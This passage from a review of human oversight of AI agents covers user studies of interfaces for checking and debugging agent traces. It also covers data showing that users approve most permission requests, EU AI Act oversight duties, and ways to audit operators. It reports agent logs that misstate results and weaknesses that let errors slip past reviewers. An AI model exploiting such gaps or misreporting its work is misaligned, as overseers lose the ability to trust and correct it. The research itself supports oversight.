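People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Each average covers 13 such rejections, and the pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds. This gives g = −41 ÷ 62 × 0.97, or about −0.65, where a negative value means the new interface took less time. The 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. Across all answers, right and wrong, the new interface saved only 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

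Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is less than a small effect (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). Readers can work out where the improvement came from using the published averages.

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | Average confidence (1–7) | New interface | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Approved a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
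| Approved a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because people accepted two more right answers. For an overseer whose job is to stop mistakes, the only measurable difference was in speed.

The new interface also made people's confidence a less useful sign of whether they were right. With the ordinary trace, people who approved a right answer were much more confident than those who approved a wrong one, so a hesitant approval was a reason to check again. With the new interface, those who approved a wrong answer were slightly more confident. Confidence in missed errors was more than a point higher than with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85). That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, and was calculated as if the 22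 ratings, which came from 12 people, were independent. Still, it is consistent with the overconfidence of people who guessed at Ms. Pac-Man's goals.

The green ticks are a likely cause. They looked like an independent check but only repeated the agent's claims, and one participant complained that a tick seems completely certain. People also tended to check whatever was easiest. Nine of the 12 participants verified the arithmetic or similar calculations, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people do this while missing an error elsewhere. In a task like the aquarium one, redoing the agent's sum with the agent's prices gives the same wrong answer.

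### Live pages in place of a log

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave people a tool as well as something to read. They began with 96 traces from agents running OpenAI's o3-medium or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed only about three of them to check the answer. The rest were dead ends, failed clicks and home pages loading.

Their tool, HANSEL, uses another language model (GPT-5.4) to pick out the web pages that led to the answer. It then reopens those pages live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the important parts highlighted in red. In one example, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user could see the wrong location on the page, change it there and read off the correct result.

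The 14 participants came from a large university. Half were in computing or engineering, and the rest were in business, economics, law, cognitive science and communication. All had used chatbots, but eight said they did not use agents. They are the closest to ordinary users in any of these experiments, although university members are unusually educated.

Each participant did eight tasks, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary list of source links. They could see the agent's full step-by-step log in both cases. The agent's answer was wrong in four of the eight tasks, and participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, so the study tested whether they could fix errors as well as notice them.

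| | Requirements checklist (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | HANSEL (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 271 → 230 seconds (errors caught) | 168 → 130 seconds (correct submissions) |
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% → 77% | 75% → 82% |
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 54% → 54% | 61% → 68% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 → 4.60 | 4.82 → 6.05 |

In both experiments, people worked faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. The evidence for the time saving is much stronger with HANSEL (p < 0.001). People using HANSEL gave four more correct answers out of 56, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). A rough calculation, which ignores that each person answered several questions, puts the true change in accuracy between a loss of 8 percentage points and a gain of 22. HANSEL may therefore improve accuracy by a useful amount, but the experiment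 was too small to show this.

In the screen recordings, people using the source links repeatedly compared the agent's answer with pages they had opened in their own browser, and some ignored the agent and did the task from scratch. They finished without leaving the interface in only 2 of 42 successful attempts, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. Much of the time saved with HANSEL seems to come from people searching less on their own.

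That trade-off is worthwhile if the tool has selected the right pages. On the 96 traces, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. Someone who never leaves the interface is unlikely to discover that a page is missing. Zhang and colleagues also observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without asking whether those actions were correct.

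### Developers looking for the cause

A person who knows an answer is wrong may still not know why. The model may have misread a page, one agent may have given another a vague instruction, or the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools may contain a bug. Experiments on finding such faults have mostly used developers, researchers and computer-science students, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well lay users could do.

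Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested AgentStepper, a debugger for agents that write and repair software, with six computer-science students and six doctoral candidates in the same subject. The debugger shows the agent's trace as two conversations, one between the agent program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. It also summarizes each message in one sentence and shows every change the agent makes to the code. Six participants used AgentStepper, and the other six read the raw logs in a code editor.

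Participants had 12 minutes to identify each of two faults. In one, a bug prevented the agent's suggested changes to a program from reaching the files. In the other, a bug stopped the agent from connecting to the isolated environment where it was supposed to build and test a program.

For each fault, one of the six people with raw logs succeeded, compared with three of the five using the debugger. (The researchers excluded one debugger user who already knew both agents.) Across both faults, people succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts (17%) with raw logs and 6 of 10 (60%) with the debugger. Hutter and Pradel describe the difference as statistically significant for both tasks, but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.24 for each. Even treating all 22 attempts as independent, which they were not, gives p ≈ 0.07. The researchers also assigned people to groups by background, to balance the groups, rather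 than at random.

In a separate task, participants answered 14 questions about what an agent had done. Those who knew more about agents generally scored higher, whichever tool they used. The debugger made little difference on this task; the median score was 67% with it and 64% without it. The success rates for the two bugs were published only by group, so they don't show whether familiarity with agents helped people find bugs.

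The debugger may have helped with the missing code changes because it offered evidence independent of the agent's own account. The log contained a success message, but the file record showed no changes. The log for one of the pizza orders was also wrong. It listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two, and the user believed the log. A summary of either log would have repeated the error.

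In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis but not repair. All 12 participants had built multi-agent systems. Each examined two failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. Participants used a chronological log for one run and DiLLS for the other. DiLLS organises the log into plans, the actions within each plan and the operations within each action, and marks which ones failed.

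In 20 minutes, participants reported an average of 2.25 failures with the log and 3.67 with DiLLS. Their confidence was 3.42 out of 5 with the log and 4.50 with DiLLS. The additional failures they reported were mostly bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a long log because a plan and its execution may be many messages apart.

However, the study had no list of correct answers, so the increase could include false alarms. Participants did have to point to evidence for each failure. They also agreed more often with DiLLS, where all three people who examined a run agreed on 58% of the failures found in it, compared with 20% for the log. But they could have agreed on failures that weren't real, because a language model had written the summaries, and if a display marks an action as failed, three people may report it because they all saw the same label.

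### Rewriting the agents' messages

Only one of these debugging experiments let people act on a diagnosis. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets users return a team of agents to any earlier message, edit it, and have the agents continue from there.

The 14 participants were research scientists and graduate students at Microsoft, all experienced with language models. Six of them first examined two failed runs of a five-agent team. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages (roughly 6,400 and 7,200 words). Participants read for about ten of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a version of it that could not rewind.

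The other eight received a summary of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. One question asked how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had batted that year. The agents had found the right table but misread it. The eight participants made 24 edits:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks and report the first row |
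| Simpler instructions | 5 | Ask only who had the most walks |
| A different plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics |

Only two of the eight participants got the agents to produce the right answer. The 95% interval for the success rate is 3% to 65%, too wide to establish how often such people would succeed. But the task was clearly hard for these participants, even though they were technically trained, knew the correct answer, and had a list of what had gone wrong.

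Participants struggled partly because they couldn't see the agents' limits. Several asked the browsing agent to visit multiple websites before replying, but it could only do one thing at a time. Language models can also respond differently to the same message on different runs, and an edit may have no visible effect until several messages later, so participants were often unsure whether a change had worked. Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the start of the run, when fewer earlier messages could weaken the new instruction's effect.

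Editing a message also corrects only the current run. The Mario players' patches changed what the bot did whenever a similar situation came up, whereas these agents would start the next baseball question with their original instructions. Participants could have made a lasting change by editing those instructions, but none did. They seemed afraid of breaking something they didn't understand.

### When the task takes hours

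Agents in late 2026 take on much longer tasks than those in these studies, and several of the results probably depend on the tasks being short. In the experiments on checking answers, people could always do the task themselves, but nobody can redo several days of work to check it. Many participants did do the task themselves, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have evened out accuracy between their two interfaces.

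Reading the trace also becomes impractical. If people need about ten minutes for 80 messages, as they did with AGDebugger, a trace of 1,000 messages would take about two hours. Good summaries would then matter much more than they did here, and so would any mistakes in them. The checklist saved 41 seconds on a four-minute review, but that figure can't be scaled up to predict how much time it would save on such a long trace.

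The share of approved answers that are wrong depends on how often the agent is wrong, which the researchers set at half the time in the checklist experiment. With the ordinary trace, 11 of the 33 answers that people approved were wrong. If an agent were wrong only 10% of the time and people still caught 54% of its errors, about 5% of approved answers would be wrong. But people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them and catch fewer than 54%. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

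The checking experiments also used questions with definite answers, and a wrong answer did no harm until somebody relied on it. An agent that works for hours may send messages or place orders long before anyone opens its trace. AGDebugger can return agents to an earlier point in their conversation, but it cannot recall an e-mail they have already sent.

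## What the results imply for oversight by lay operators

An operator who oversees a learned agent at work needs all four jobs to go right: noticing, localising, repairing and checking. The chance that a given fault ends in a sound repair is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(sound repair) = P(N) × P(L | N) × P(R | N, L) × P(C | N, L, R),

where N means noticing the failure, L localising the fault, R making a repair that works, and C ending up with no regressions. The bar means "given", so each factor covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps. The product can't be larger than its smallest factor.

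Operators who can patch a failure without locating its fault, as the Mario players did, have a shorter chain of probabilities, P(N) × P(R | N) × P(C | N, R), but they still have to notice the failure first.

The published rates come from different people working on different agents, so they should not be used together in the formula. Invented numbers are enough to illustrate it. Suppose an agent has 100 faults. Twenty cause failures that anyone can see, such as Mario getting stuck at a pipe, and the other 80 have effects that are easy to overlook.

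| Illustrative figures | Visible failures | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 20 | 80 |
| Operator notices | 95% | 20% |
| Localises, having noticed | 90% | 50% |
| Repairs, having localised | 90% | 90% |
| Leaves no regressions, having repaired | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a sound repair | 69% | 8% |
| Expected sound repairs | 13.9 | 6.5 |

This operator repairs 90% of the faults they localise, yet only about 20 of the 100 faults end in a sound repair. A perfect repair tool would raise the total to about 23. Raising the share of hidden faults the operator notices from 20% to 40% would bring the total to about 27. An organisation that tracked only the 90% repair rate would probably not spend its money on improving detection, where the gain is larger.

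### Adding more reviewers

One way to notice more is to have several people look. In the strategy-game experiment, gamers who used the review procedure had an average recall of 0.233. If that is each reviewer's chance of finding any given bug (a simplification, since the score includes partial credit), five people working independently would together find

1 − (1 − 0.233)⁵ ≈ 73%

of the bugs. Without the procedure, where recall was 0.080, five people would find about 34%. Finding 95% would take 12 reviewers with the procedure and 36 without it.

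The real figures would be lower because some bugs are harder than others for everybody. If each reviewer had a 46.6% chance of finding each bug in one half of the set and no chance of finding the rest, average recall would still be 0.233, but five reviewers would find only 48% of the bugs on average, and no number of reviewers could find more than 50%. Differences between reviewers don't lower the figures in this way, provided the organisation picks its reviewers at random.

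Bug 6 is weak evidence of such a blind spot by itself, even though all 32 people in the control group missed it. If each person had an 8% chance of finding any given bug, all 32 would miss a particular bug about 7% of the time, and there would be an even chance that they would all miss at least one of ten bugs. The flaw in the *Space Invaders* agent is a more convincing example because none of the 60 participants named it from the videos, and recruiting more people to watch the same videos would have added very little.

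Reviewers who use the same display will all miss faults that it doesn't show. Khanna and colleagues showed people five of the agent's 20 possible first moves, so no reviewer could have seen a fault that appeared only in the other 15. A second kind of evidence, such as a different display or a set of automatic tests, may therefore be more useful than another reviewer using the same display.

Somebody also has to sort the reports. People using the procedure filed 13.2 each, so five of them would produce 66 reports containing at most about seven of the ten bugs. The first reviewer's reports would contain 2.3 bugs on average, but the fifth's would add only 0.8 new ones, or one for every 16 reports. At five minutes per report, sorting all 66 would take five and a half hours.

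Whoever sorts the reports would need to know the agent well. Even though Khanna and colleagues had a list of the correct answers, two researchers who independently scored the same sample of reports reached only about 81% agreement. An organisation with a faulty agent has no such list, so it may end up needing the specialist whom the lay reviewers were supposed to replace just to sort their reports.

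### How people supervise agents at work

Participants in an experiment are usually looking for mistakes, whereas people using an agent at work are trying to get something done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use agents in practice, mostly from records of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users had to approve each action by default but could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions more than 40% of the time.

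Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records also don't show how many errors users let through. People who reach 750 sessions are a selected group, since anyone who found the agent hard to control could have given up earlier. Most users were writing software, which they can test by running it.

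In products that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of the agents' tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a person. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. About 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions a day.

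More recent figures suggest that approving each action is a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. So the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

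Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of that decline may come from differences between people, as testers who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Still, the sample is far larger than in any of the debugging experiments, and the testers probably understood computer commands better than most lay operators.

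Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans may have been unsuitable more often. But a plan also describes what the agent intends to do for the user, which users can compare with what they want, whereas judging a single command requires knowing what it will do to the computer.

Time pressure can make approval less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one said they often approve requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish something. Another felt that following an agent too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents relatively small tasks, which made the results easier to review. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company. Most had generous budgets and tools,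 which many operators can't expect.

### What EU law requires of overseers

For AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, human oversight will be a legal duty. Under the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

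- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control, usually for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor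 and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

Under both articles, the overseer's task is mainly to notice that something is wrong and then override or stop the system. Neither article requires the overseer to repair the system or test a repair for regressions. Oversight therefore depends mostly on noticing, P(N), which is where people did worst in the experiments. An overseer who doesn't notice a failure won't press the stop button, and a deployer who has seen no sign of a fault has no reason to suspend the system.

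Article 26 also sets no minimum recall for overseers and no test they have to pass. It doesn't require training in machine learning, so someone who knows the task well might qualify. A deployer could conclude that its staff were competent without ever measuring how many faults they find.

The wording on automation bias has a related weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments contain examples of both. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested showed misleading green ticks, and the practitioner who approved requests in a rush was responding to a deadline. Telling these users about automation bias would not have removed the ticks or the deadline.

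Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, 0.4² = 16% get past both. But suppose the 60% is an average, because each person has a 90% chance of catching the easy half of false matches and a 30% chance of catching the hard half. Then (0.1² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 25% get past both. The second person still helps, but less than if all false matches were equally hard to catch.

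The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

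The same regulation weakened a separate duty on providers and deployers, who used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Attendance at a literacy course would therefore be weak evidence that someone can do the job in Article 26.

### How much training can do

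A person who can predict what an agent normally does has a better chance of noticing when it does something else. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, measured how well people learn to do this from a small number of examples. They defined a user's knowledge of a robot as

K = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ 1[π_R(s) = π_U(s)],

where |S| is the number of possible states, π_R(s) is what the robot does in state s, and π_U(s) is what the user expects it to do. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so K is the share of states in which the user would predict correctly.

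Their system, AI Teacher, chooses examples by keeping track of the theories a user might hold. One theory about a rescue robot might be that it always does the nearest job first, and another that it always picks up the patient first. After each example, the system updates the probability b(e) that the user believes theory e:

b′(e) ∝ π_e(a | s) × b(e),

where π_e(a | s) is how likely the robot would be to take action a in state s if the theory were true. If the robot drives past the patient to put out a fire, "patient first" becomes much less likely. The system then searches for the examples that should improve the user's predictions most. Users can also set up a situation themselves and ask what the robot would do.

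The 24 participants, aged 18 to 31, came from Rice University, and most had no experience with robots. Each learned about three simulated robots from 25 examples per robot, then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do in a given situation. They got 75% right on average, which is a good result for so few examples, especially as one robot, which sorted recycling, had about 80,000 possible states.

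Participants had the most trouble with a navigation robot that had only 400 states. It sometimes drove backwards, which people didn't expect. They had difficulty with behaviour that seemed unnatural to them, as they did with the agent that was trying to die in *Ms. Pac-Man*. However, everyone saw the recycling robot last, so practice may have made it seem easier.

For the recycling robot, people who could mix the system's examples with their own scored 90%, compared with 68% for people who saw only examples chosen by an earlier algorithm. Across all three robots, however, the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17). Everyone received 25 examples, so the experiment shows how much people learned from that number but not how much time an employer should set aside for training.

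All three robots were working as intended, so Qian and Unhelkar's participants never had to spot a fault. An accuracy of 75% would not take them very far. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, and an operator is surprised by every mistake but also by 25% of the correct actions. Then only

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99) ≈ 4%

of the surprises point to a real mistake. An operator who reported every surprise would soon learn to ignore them. Training could still help if it concentrated on the situations where a mistake would do the most harm, and if operators practised on faulty agents as well as sound ones.

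### Which repairs to leave to operators

The case for giving lay operators repair tools applies to failures they can see and describe. Twelve of the 13 people in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's study got Mario through the level. The operator is also often the only person who knows what the agent should have done. If every complaint went to a specialist, the failure would stay unfixed while the operator waited.

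People miss most hidden faults, and their confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. This supports regular audits by specialists and automatic tests that don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The evidence for using specialists is mostly indirect, because none of the experiments had laypeople and machine-learning experts search for the same faults. Computer scientists who read raw agent logs found the fault in only 2 of 12 attempts, so replacing a lay operator's unaided judgement with an expert's can't be relied on to solve the problem.

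The two arguments concern different steps in the process, so an organisation can act on both. It could let operators fix the bugs they notice, under conditions that limit the damage from any they miss.

Patches should be easy to reverse, and the operator should record when each one applies, what the new behaviour is and what it is for. Before a patch takes effect, the system should show other recorded situations that match it. Someone who wrote a rule for one skeleton at a bridge would then see the matching cases with two skeletons. Switching off a patch restores the old policy but does not undo what the agent did while the patch was active, so irreversible actions need a separate limit, such as a spending cap or a delay before e-mails go out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, in which the choice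 of strategy affected how often users faced problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. This is a reason to rely more on limits set in advance than on correction afterwards.

Each patch also needs a regression test before release, on situations the operator did not use when writing the patch. If the patch breaks 1% of the situations the agent used to handle, the chance that n randomly chosen tests reveal at least one regression is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 40% with 50 tests and 95% with 300. Lay operators will not watch 300 clips after every edit, so a computer has to compare the agent's behavior before and after the patch, and an expert has to define beforehand what counts as a failure. If the agent behaves differently from run to run, each situation needs several runs.

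Operators also need scheduled, structured reviews, because a repair tool helps only with failures that someone has already noticed. Fern, a researcher on the strategy-game project, told Oregon State University that people's success varied widely when they could explore the agent however they liked. Software can suggest where to look. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for automatic monitors. The monitors have to find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption about incomplete instructions, and point to the evidence. Good results on this benchmark would not show that operators make better decisions with such a monitor.

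An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known faults in a copy of the agent, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If reviewers find 5 of 20, managers can roughly estimate their recall at 25%, though this will be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than natural ones. Article 26 leaves deployers to work out how to show that reviewers are competent, and this estimate is one kind of evidence they could use.

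Finally, operators need an expert they can call and clear rules about when to call. The rules should use events that a system can detect: a patch fails its regression test, two patches overlap, the same failure returns after a repair, or two reviewers disagree. If operators call only when they feel unsure, they will miss the mistakes they make confidently. The operator should be able to send the expert the recorded situation, the patch and the test results, and to suspend the agent until the expert answers. Under Article 26, an organisation that finds a risk in a high-risk system will have to suspend it and inform the provider, so the operator needs the authority to stop the agent without first proving what is wrong with it.
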